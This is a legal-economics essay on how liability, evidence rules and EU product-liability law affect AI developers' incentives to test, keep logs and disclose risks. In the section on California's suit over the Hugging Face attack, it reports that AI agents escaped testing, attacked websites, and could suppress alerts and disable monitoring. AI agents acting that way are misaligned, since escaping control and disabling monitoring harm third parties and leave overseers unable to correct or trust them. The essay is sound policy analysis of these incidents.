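A director who ignores a warning risks more in court than one who never received it. A company can also increase its legal risk by testing its products, because the results may become evidence against it.

### How test results raise the bill

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users to kill themselves. Ramakrishnan explains how such results can cost the company money in court. If a user died by suicide, the results would help the family prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, and would show that the developer knew about the risk when it released the chatbot. If the developer knew the risk was serious and did little about it, the jury could add punitive damages.

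Testing can also help the company, which can use it as evidence of reasonable care. And companies have reasons besides liability to avoid testing, since bad results can damage their reputation and attract public scrutiny. Liability matters when, added to these other considerations, it changes the company's decision about whether to test.

Suppose a new product has a 20% chance of containing a hazard that would do $50 million of harm. A test that always finds the hazard costs $2 million, and a repair that removes it costs $20 million. On average, testing and repairing if necessary costs $6 million ($2 million + 20% × $20 million), while selling the product untested costs society $10 million (20% × $50 million), so the test is worth doing. Whether the company does it depends on what the law makes it pay for.

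| What the company must pay for | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost of testing and repairing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm (strict liability) | $10 million | $6 million | Test |
| Only harm from hazards it knew about | $0 | $6 million | Don't test |
| All the harm, but claimants can trace it to the company only 40% of the time | $4 million | $6 million | Don't test |

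If the company must pay only for hazards it knew about, finding a hazard creates a liability. Under strict liability, the company tests only if claimants can trace the harm more than 60% of the time.

### What happened with toxic products

The most detailed argument that companies respond to this incentive concerns chemicals. People who develop cancer decades after an exposure must show that the chemical can cause that cancer, which usually takes scientific research. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, distinguishes two reasons the research may be missing. Scientists cannot answer some questions, for example because experimenting on people would be unethical. They could answer others with ordinary tests, but nobody has paid for them. Courts place the burden of both kinds of uncertainty on the claimant.

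The manufacturer is usually best placed to run those tests. It knows what the product contains, which may be a trade secret, and it can change the design before selling anything. Injured people can seldom afford the research, and the government does little of it. By 1987, federal agencies had nominated 594 substances for animal cancer studies, and the government had completed studies of 308. Each study takes about six to eight years. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore usually expect to avoid liability for slow-developing diseases.

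Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. We would expect this if companies were avoiding tests, but it doesn't show that liability was the reason. Customers rarely reward long-term safety research, and regulation, like liability, could discourage it. American law required companies to report whatever safety information they had about new chemicals, so a company that had done no research had nothing to report. Only about 17% of the reports contained any information on long-term safety. Wagner considered liability only partly responsible and noted that nobody seemed to have measured its effect on this kind of testing. A better test of that effect would compare states that changed their rules on proving causation with states that did not, as researchers have done with malpractice caps.

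Margaret Berger, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan cites, also explained in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997) why a company might rationally decide not to test and disclose. She proposed that claimants no longer have to prove that a substance can cause their kind of injury. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* defends courts' traditional insistence on this proof and criticises claimants' attempts to get around it. Without the requirement, companies would sometimes pay for diseases that their products did not cause, which could drive useful products off the market.

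Wagner's argument applies less to injuries that appear immediately or have only one likely cause, because claimants can prove causation without the company's research. Some AI harms are like this. When a chatbot encourages a suicide, the conversation may survive as evidence, and a company whose servers are attacked can often trace the attacker. Other harms are more like toxic exposure. If a user's mental health declines over months, or a criminal learns a technique from one of several models, the developer's own tests may be the best evidence of what its model can do.

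### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

In the table, strict liability leads the company to test as long as claimants can trace the harm. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. A company that will have to pay for any harm gains by learning how to prevent it, so it investigates exactly as much as society would want. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether courts consider the decision to investigate or only the level of care. In a related model, Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can lead to too much investigation, because a company that learns what the standard requires and meets it escapes all liability.

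Wagner objects that Shavell's result assumes claimants can win without the company's research. If they can't, the bottom row of the table describes the company's position under strict liability.

Insurance can also discourage a company from looking for danger. In the example, a company that doesn't test could insure against all the harm for a fair premium of $10 million. If it tests, it faces an 80% chance of paying only $2 million and a 20% chance of paying $22 million for the test and the repair. Testing is cheaper on average, but a small company that couldn't survive a $22 million bill might prefer the certain $10 million. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that, for this reason, even free information can leave a company that dislikes risk worse off, under both strict liability and negligence.

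Ramakrishnan adds that knowing about a danger is still risky for a company under strict liability, because evidence of wrongdoing can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. If the repair in the example removes only nine-tenths of the risk, a 2% chance of the $50 million accident remains. Testing and repairing then costs the company $7 million, including $1 million in expected damages, which is still less than not testing. But if the test records led a jury to add $200 million in punitive damages after an accident, the expected cost would rise to $11 million, and the company would save $1 million by not testing.

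Even a small chance of punitive damages for not testing could reverse this result, because the accident is ten times as likely without the test and repair. If a jury had a 2.5% chance of imposing the same $200 million on a company that hadn't tested, testing and not testing would cost the company the same. At any higher chance, testing would be cheaper. Strict liability therefore fails to encourage testing mainly when juries punish companies that knew about a danger but almost never punish those that chose not to look for it.

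The need to prove causation can also influence how a developer releases a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log what customers do with it. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy without leaving such logs. Suppose releasing the model through the developer's servers has a 1% chance of enabling a $100 million cyberattack, which victims could trace to the model 80% of the time. Publishing the weights doubles the chance of an attack, but victims could trace it only 10% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $800,000 for the safer release and $200,000 for the riskier one.

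Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here. If courts found it careless to publish the weights but reasonable to choose the safer release, the developer would expect to pay $200,000 for publishing and nothing for the safer release. This would give the developer a reason to choose the safer release, but a weak one. A developer that earned an extra $300,000 by publishing the weights would still publish them, even though doing so adds $1 million of expected harm.

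### Rules against deliberate ignorance

Under negligence law, a company that didn't know about a danger can still be liable if a reasonable company would have discovered it. American courts also say that manufacturers must test their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a leading asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer "has a duty to test and inspect his product". If courts applied this duty to the company in the example, not knowing about the hazard would no longer reduce its liability to zero.

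But as Wagner points out, even with this duty the claimant must still prove that the product caused the injury, and may be unable to do so because the company never tested it. If claimants could trace the harm to the product only 40% of the time, the company would expect to pay $4 million for breaching its duty and $6 million for complying.

The law also treats some people as if they knew what they deliberately avoided learning, a doctrine called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said the doctrine applies to a defendant who believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. It could apply to a developer that cancelled a test because it expected a bad result. It would be much harder to apply to one that never considered the danger or had only a general suspicion that its models might be unsafe.

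Judges and juries sometimes go further when a company's conduct has destroyed evidence or prevented anyone from collecting it. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a Missouri appeals court excused gaps in the proof of causation because a chemical plant had failed to record its toxic releases. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning*, a federal appeals court upheld $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages over silicone breast implants. There was evidence that the company had rushed development, tested too little and ignored what it knew about harm to patients. Such cases make ignorance riskier, but companies can't easily predict when courts will be this flexible.

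Testing can also provide a defence. Some states protect a manufacturer from liability for dangers that the best research available at the time of sale could not have revealed. Wagner thinks this protection is too unreliable to encourage much testing. Other states reject the defence, and claimants often have some choice over where to sue. New Jersey's highest court allowed it in a drug case in 1984 but refused it in an asbestos case two years later. A company that tests thoroughly but falls slightly short of the standard can lose the defence, and claimants can then use its test results against it.

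Under Wagner's proposed reform, a manufacturer that ran comprehensive tests and found its product safe would be immune from suits over hidden long-term harm. If it had not done even basic tests, courts would presume that the product caused a claimant's illness when the claimant had been exposed to it and the link was plausible. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare. In the example, the company would then test its product, because otherwise it would pay close to the full $10 million.

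Under the immunity, people injured by a danger that the tests missed would receive nothing. This could be a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals, since laboratories have standard methods for animal studies but researchers are still developing tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models. Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) builds on another idea, Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which would use tort law to produce the missing research. A company that expected to eventually pay for the research would gain less by avoiding it.

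### Testing in the suit over Adam Raine's death

Both sides in *Raine*, the suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, cite OpenAI's safety testing. In the passages of the complaint that Ramakrishnan quotes, the family alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, one day ahead of Google's Gemini, and "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week" to do so. They also allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour.

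OpenAI says in its answer that GPT-4o passed the company's pre-release tests, which covered risks to users' mental health, and cites a safety scorecard it published.

The family mainly criticizes OpenAI for testing too little, which suggests that skipping tests can be risky for a developer too. Plaintiffs in several other suits over suicides and a killing make similar allegations. If juries accept them, developers will have more reason to test before releasing a model. But the suits also show that keeping records is risky, because an internal warning or a request for more time can become evidence that managers knew testing was inadequate. A developer could respond by giving its safety staff more time, or by discouraging them from putting objections in writing.

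Lawsuits can uncover dangers. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawyers have helped bring about car recalls by investigating defects. Some scholars prefer negligence to strict liability because claimants who must prove carelessness have to find out how a company made its decisions. The *Raine* complaint suggests that claimants may investigate even when they don't have to, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase the award.

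### California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows more directly what can happen when an AI developer investigates a failure and publishes the results. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. It published its own detailed technical report and an independent one that it had commissioned. California sued the company on November 16.

Some of the state's allegations seem to come from published investigations. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint mentions OpenAI's disclosure in early October that AI agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also uses a research report OpenAI published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

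The California Attorney General says in the complaint that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had published the same figures in August. OpenAI says it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, and the Attorney General treats this as evidence of poor monitoring.

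But California also relies on what OpenAI did not publish. The company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas largely with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

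The suit therefore gives other developers reasons both to publish and to stay silent. What they publish may be used as evidence of poor safety, but publishing only part of what they know may support a claim of deception. The penalties for deception could be small. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, or roughly $270,000 in total if a court counts each undisclosed incident as one violation. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could cost far more.

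Hugging Face discovered the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by staying silent. The later findings about disabled monitoring came from inside OpenAI, which might have been able to hide them. A developer deciding whether to publish such findings has more reason to worry about the California suit than one whose model has visibly harmed another company.

OpenAI's behaviour so far only weakly supports the fear that lawsuits silence developers. The state announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, yet OpenAI published damaging findings in October and November. It might have published more without the threat of a suit, and it may publish less now that the state has used its reports in court. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages AI developers from looking for danger, but he bases this on their incentives and on experience with other products,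 not on observations of what they have tested or disclosed. The effect would also be hard to observe, because there is no record of the tests developers choose not to run.

### Penalties for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures increase liability for failing to look for risks. A developer that lost a tort suit would owe damages beyond compensation if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It would also owe more if it had not periodically hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for not having used such experts.

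In the testing example, extra damages can restore the incentive to test, but the amount needed depends on how often claimants can trace the harm.

| Chance that claimants can trace the harm | Total award needed to make testing the cheaper choice | Extra damages on top of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | Just over $50 million at most | Almost none |
| 40% | More than $75 million | More than $25 million |
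| 10% | More than $300 million | More than $250 million |
| 0% | No award is enough | No amount is enough |

The penalty applies only after a claimant has won, which usually requires proof of causation. It is therefore weakest when the company's ignorance of a danger makes causation hardest to prove. Very large penalties may also exceed what a developer can pay.

Requiring independent experts also creates problems. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the leading organisations that test AI models depend on developers for access, and that many have founders who used to work for those developers. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report may soften its findings. The experts' reports can also become evidence, as METR's figures may have done in California, so a developer might avoid hiring experts unless the penalty for not hiring them was high enough.

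Ramakrishnan also proposes penalising a developer after a catastrophe for omitting a specific precaution that a comparable developer had used and that might have prevented the harm. This would give developers a reason to learn from their competitors' safety work, but it would not help with a danger that no developer had investigated.

Ramakrishnan concludes that such penalties probably can't overcome developers' incentive to avoid learning about risks, and that governments must require developers to investigate those risks before harm occurs. In 2024, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks regulation is urgent because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

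In the example, a law requiring the test and any necessary repair would cost the company $6 million and prevent the $10 million of expected harm, even if no claimant could ever trace the harm. The regulator would have to know which tests to require, which is difficult when the most serious risks are poorly understood. It would also have to require companies to look for danger, not just report what they already know. Under the law on new chemicals, companies that had done no long-term safety research could comply by saying so.

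## Rules of evidence: records, disclosure and presumptions

A developer that looks for dangers in its system can still decide how much to record and how long to keep the records. The rules of evidence influence that choice because they determine which side wins when neither can show what happened.

### When keeping logs pays

In an American civil case, the claimant must usually prove that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

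Suppose an AI agent is involved in accidents that each do $10 million of harm. A defect in the agent causes half of them, and the developer is liable for those. Detailed logs would always show whether a defect caused the accident, and keeping them costs $0.5 million per accident. Without logs, claimants win 20% of the time.

| Rule | Developer's cost per accident without logs | Cost with logs | Cheaper choice |
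|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may keep its logs secret | $2 million | $1.5 million | Keep logs |
| It must hand over any logs it has | $2 million | $5.5 million | Keep no logs |
| It must hand over its logs, and courts presume a defect if it has none | $9 million | $5.5 million | Keep logs |

If the logs can stay secret, the developer produces the ones that clear it and withholds the rest. Claimants then win only a fifth of the cases in which the agent was to blame. A duty to disclose stops this, but it also makes it cheaper to keep no logs. The last row assumes that the presumption lets claimants win 90% of cases without logs. The developer then keeps logs and pays an average of $5 million in damages per accident, which equals the harm its agent causes.

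In general, if disclosure is compulsory, a developer that cares only about money keeps logs when

w > f + c/h,

where w is the claimant's chance of winning without logs, f is the share of accidents the agent causes, c is the cost of the logs and h is the harm. Here w must exceed 55%. Logs also help engineers find faults, and the developer would keep them under the second rule if this were worth more than $3.5 million per accident.

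### Missing and destroyed records

American federal courts come closest to the second rule. Claimants can demand relevant documents, but companies have no general duty to create them. A company must preserve its records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If it then carelessly loses electronic records, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets the judge repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge may also tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

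A self-interested developer would therefore log little, or delete its logs on a short, regular schedule that began long before any dispute. Once a suit was likely, it would have to decide whether to risk destroying any logs it still had. Suppose those logs would certainly lose it the $10 million case. If it deletes them, it has a 50% chance of getting caught, in which case the jury's presumption gives the claimant a 90% chance of winning. If it isn't caught, the claimant has a 20% chance. Deleting the logs therefore lowers its expected payment from $10 million to $5.5 million (50% × $9 million + 50% × $2 million). A presumption alone can't deter this, because even if it guaranteed that the claimant won, the developer would owe no more than if it had kept the logs. The court would have to add a fine of at least $9 million when the developer was caught. Judges can also enter judgment against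 the company, and destroying evidence can be a crime.

Courts sometimes help claimants when a defendant's carelessness is why evidence doesn't exist. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody saw how they died. California's highest court made the motel prove that its violations had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could treat a developer the same way for carelessly releasing an agent without logs, but the court would first have to find that a reasonable developer would have kept logs.

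Keeping everything also reduces users' privacy, since a chatbot's logs contain their private conversations. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

### Repairs after an accident

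A company that fixes its product after an accident might seem to admit that the product was dangerous. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 therefore stops claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning.

Suppose a developer faces a $10 million claim that it has a 50% chance of losing. A repair would cost $1 million and save $2.5 million in future damages. If the jury could hear about the repair, the developer's chance of losing would rise to 70%, adding $2 million to its expected liability, so it would leave the fault alone. Rule 407 bars evidence of the repair as proof of negligence or a defect, so the developer would make the repair.

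If the repair would save $30 million, the developer makes it under either rule. California's highest court used similar reasoning in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), when it held that the state's version of Rule 407 does not apply to strict product liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence of a repair out of one. The same reasoning probably applies to the developer of a popular chatbot, so Rule 407 matters most for products with few users or faults that seldom cause harm.

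A company's lawyers can plan for the federal rule's limits. Claimants may use a repair to show that it was feasible only if the company disputes feasibility, so the company will usually concede it. The rule also covers only repairs made after the claimant's injury. If a developer changed its chatbot after one suicide and a second user later died, the second family could use the change as evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

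The most important limit on the rule against using later repairs to prove fault is that it may not cover analysis of the failure. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not exclude a stress test conducted after a crash, because a test is not itself a repair. A developer can fix its model without the fix being used to prove fault, but a jury may see a memo explaining what went wrong. This gives the developer a reason to make the repair and write little about why.

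### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, changes several of these rules. It covers products first sold or put into use from December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction published in May 2026 made the start a day earlier.

Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and the directive's introductory recitals list AI systems as an example. A developer is strictly liable for harm from a defective system. A system is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and its ability to learn after sale is relevant to that judgment. Information is not a product, however. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong and harmful health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective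 product. A chatbot developer may argue that its model's answers are information too, and claimants would reply that the software malfunctioned.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

- A claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect.
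- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

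The defendant can rebut each presumption. In the earlier example, a developer could no longer withhold the logs that hurt its case. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Courts can require a company to compile existing data into a new document, but they can't require it to produce logs that it never kept. So a developer without logs would seem to avoid the presumption that applies when a defendant refuses disclosure.

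The presumption for broken safety rules partly closes this gap. According to the recitals, it applies when a product lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. But Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the main deadline for high-risk systems has moved to December 2, 2027. Until then, and for AI systems that are not high-risk, claimants will often have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. Whether that rule makes logging worthwhile depends on how generous courts are to claimants. In the example, if the rule raised the claimant's chance from 20% to 40%, keeping no logs would still be cheaper.

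Developers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing under this defence by skipping a known test that would have revealed the danger. The defence could protect a developer if nobody had yet invented such a test, which gives the industry as a whole less reason to invent one.

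The defence also becomes harder to use over time. Courts can consider what became discoverable while the manufacturer still controlled the product, and that control lasts as long as the manufacturer can update it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers must therefore keep up with new research. Countries may keep existing laws that remove the defence if they notify the European Commission by December 9.

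The directive doesn't change the difference between awards for deaths and injuries, because national law still determines how courts calculate compensation. But Article 15 forbids countries from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The 1985 directive allowed such caps, and Germany set its cap at €85 million.

Governments had until December 9 to put the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules will cover apps and AI systems from December 9. Austria is late. Its consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December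 4. A directive binds governments, not companies, so until Austria passes a law, its courts must apply the old one, interpreting it to fit the directive as far as possible.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive leaves large gaps. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or data loss. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. It also exempts a manufacturer that never put the product on the market or into use. Hugging Face probably couldn't have used the directive against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company and the agents that attacked it were running on experimental models.

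In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault under national law. It would have covered claims by businesses and, where national law allowed, claims for losses such as those from discrimination. A deployer could also have been liable. The Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the example of a company that flies delivery drones without following the instructions.

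The proposal contained two main rules of evidence. The first would have let courts order developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence or, according to the European Parliament's summary, preserve it. People could have asked for evidence before suing, whereas the Product Liability Directive provides for disclosure only once a case has begun. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, according to the law blog EU Law Analysis (2023).

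Second, if the defendant had broken a relevant rule and this had probably affected what the AI system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the damage. This would have helped victims who couldn't prove that a safety test the defendant skipped would have prevented their injury.

A self-interested deployer would have had more reason to follow the instructions and keep proof that it had. But the duty to preserve evidence would have arisen too late to help if nobody had created the records.

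The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant to support it, and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that its fines punish companies without compensating victims.

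Socialist and Green members want the Commission to propose AI liability rules again. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a law would address accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answers that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

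### Models that leave no usage logs

Missing records can also reward a developer for choosing a riskier release, as in Ramakrishnan's example of published model weights. With the earlier figures, a developer under strict liability would expect to pay $800,000 if it hosted the model but only $200,000 if it published the weights, because publishing would reduce the share of attacks that victims could trace from 80% to 10%.

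These figures assume the developer keeps logs on its own servers. If it didn't, and victims could again trace only 10% of attacks, its expected liability would fall to $100,000. The lack of logs would also make it harder to spot criminals using the model, so the chance of a $100 million attack might rise from 1% to 1.5%. The developer's expected liability would then be $150,000, still less than for publishing the weights. A developer that cared only about liability would therefore keep the model on its servers and log nothing. Requiring logs for hosted models would remove that option but make publishing the weights more attractive by comparison, unless the law also dealt with untraceable attacks.

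One remedy is to multiply damages, as in the example of the bolt maker. If only a tenth of attacks can be traced after publication, a court would have to award $1 billion for each traced attack, which might exceed what the developer owns or what the US Constitution allows.

American courts have also held companies liable when victims couldn't tell whose product hurt them. Many companies sold the drug DES to pregnant women, some of whose daughters developed cancer years later. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which Ramakrishnan cites, California's highest court let victims recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market.

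Suppose five developers publish similar models, each with a 2% chance of enabling a $100 million attack. The total expected harm is $10 million. If each developer pays a fifth of the damages for every attack, each expects to pay $2 million, which equals the expected harm from its own model. Victims would still have to show that the attacker used one of the five models. If one model were much more dangerous than the others, its developer would pay too little and the rest too much.

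The Product Liability Directive might increase the advantage of publishing weights. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that published weights to promote its paid services might not qualify. A developer that hosts its model is also liable for failing to supply safety updates. One that publishes the weights cannot update copies on other people's computers, so its responsibility for dangers that emerge later may end sooner. Companies hit by a cyberattack can't claim under the directive in any case.

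### Investigations run by lawyers

After a serious failure, a company needs to find out what happened and may also expect a lawsuit. Legal privilege protects its confidential communications with its lawyers, and the work-product doctrine protects many documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. A self-interested developer would have its lawyers hire the investigators, so that their report looked like preparation for a lawsuit.

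This often happens after data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others involved in responding to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited the investigators' direct contact with the company, and restricted which employees could see the investigators' conclusions. Some lawyers preferred that investigators write no report. Lawyers also often refused to share written findings with insurers, who could have used them to learn which precautions work.

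The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and that fear of lawsuits contributes to them, but they can't show how many later breaches better reports would have prevented. AI developers may also behave differently, since OpenAI published its own report and an independent one after the attack on Hugging Face.

Court decisions help explain the lawyers' caution. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give claimants Mandiant's report. Mandiant already had a contract for such work, so the bank would probably have commissioned a similar report even without litigation. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Companies could respond by hiring a new investigator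 who doesn't know their systems and showing the report to as few people as possible, both of which would make it harder to learn from the incident.

### Protecting analysis without hiding facts

Legislators could respond by protecting incident reports from use in court. Companies would then have less reason to avoid writing them, but victims might lose the evidence they need. In the first example, letting the developer withhold its logs encouraged it to keep them, but people injured by a defective agent then won only a fifth of their cases.

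American aviation law separates facts from analysis. Claimants suing for damages after a crash can use the factual reports of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigators, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause. Pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if they report it promptly.

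*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a similar voluntary, anonymous database for AI incidents, together with mandatory disclosure of severe ones. It also suggests that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Anonymity may be hard to preserve, because so few companies build the most advanced models that details of an incident could identify the developer. A small company that uses AI agents would be easier to keep anonymous.

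Under a proposal by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, material from a company's investigation of a cyberattack would stay confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but the company would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. For AI, a similar rule could protect an engineer's opinion about why safeguards failed, while giving victims the model's logs, the dates of earlier warnings and the results of safety tests.

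Protecting an investigation's analysis but not its facts is better for victims than protecting the whole investigation, and better for learning than making every candid remark available to claimants. Test results are the main difficulty because they are both facts that victims need and products of the investigations that the law is meant to encourage. If developers had to disclose test results, they could avoid doing so by not running the tests. The law would therefore need to combine protection for analysis with a duty to keep logs and run certain tests, or with a presumption against developers that had not done so.

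## Switching off, handing over control and refusing to help

Logs can also show whether an AI system was still running when someone got hurt. Courts hold people liable for causing harm much more readily than for failing to prevent it, so a company might pay less if its system switches off, hands over control or refuses to help, even when this makes an injury more likely.

### The duty not to make things worse

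In English and American law, a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning generally has no duty to help. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court described the underlying distinction as one between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit. A court tells the two apart by asking what would have happened if the defendant had never got involved.

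The judgment discusses two fires, one on each side of this line. In the first, firefighters turned off a building's sprinklers, and the fire then destroyed the building. The fire brigade was liable because it couldn't show that the building would have burned down if the firefighters had stayed away. In the second, firefighters couldn't get enough water to save a chapel. The brigade wasn't liable, because the chapel would have burned without them too.

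People can also make matters worse by causing another rescuer to stop helping. In the *Tindall* case, a driver who had skidded on black ice in 2014 tried to warn other motorists. He left in an ambulance after the police arrived. The police then took away their warning sign and drove off with the ice still on the road, and less than half an hour later a head-on crash killed two people. The widow of one of them argued that without the police, the first driver would have kept warning people. The UK Supreme Court accepted that the police would have owed other motorists a duty if they should have known they were causing him to stop. But they had no reason to think he was anything other than a victim, so her claim failed.

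American law has similar rules. The Pennsylvania case *Filter v. McCabe* (1998) quotes one from the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Someone who takes charge of a helpless person must take reasonable care while in charge, and is liable for stopping if this leaves that person "in a worse position than when the actor took charge". The Kansas case *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream* includes a related rule. Someone who undertakes to protect another person is liable if their carelessness increases the danger, or if that person comes to harm by relying on them.

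These rules can reward a provider for withdrawing its service. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of dying without help, and a service cuts this to 4% for as long as it continues. If the service stops and the risk returns to 10%, the person is no worse off than at the start, so the provider may owe nothing. But suppose the person relied on the service instead of calling a friend, who would have cut the risk to 3%. If it is now too late to call, the service has left them worse off, and the provider may be liable. A provider worried about liability would be safest if it never started helping.

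Carmakers get less protection from the distinction between acts and omissions. English courts look at an activity as a whole, so a driver who forgets the handbrake is liable when the car rolls away, even though forgetting is an omission. A company whose car drives into danger and then switches off has likewise created the danger. The company still gains by handing control to a human, because that person can share the blame.

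### A handover one second before a crash

In this invented example, a self-driving car is about a second from a possible crash that would do $5 million of harm. The software can keep control or hand it over to a person who isn't ready.

| | Keep control | Hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash | 20% | 60% |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $3 million |
| Maker's share of the blame | 100% | 10% |
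| Maker's expected liability | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| Maker's expected liability if the law counts the system as still engaged | $1 million | $3 million |

Handing over saves the maker $700,000 and adds $2 million to the expected harm. The driver and the victims bear the other $2.7 million.

The last row shows the effect of a rule that treats the system as engaged if it was in control at any time during, say, the 10 seconds before impact. The maker now pays in full for a crash whichever option it chooses, so it prefers the option with fewer crashes, which is sometimes handing over control. If the sensors had failed and the car would crash 90% of the time on its own, keeping control would cost the maker $4.5 million and handing over would cost $3 million.

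A less drastic change would also work, because handing over stops being cheaper once the maker bears more than a third of the blame. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned Tesla 33%. With that share, the handover would cost $0.99 million, almost the same as keeping control. But a maker can't be sure what share a jury will choose.

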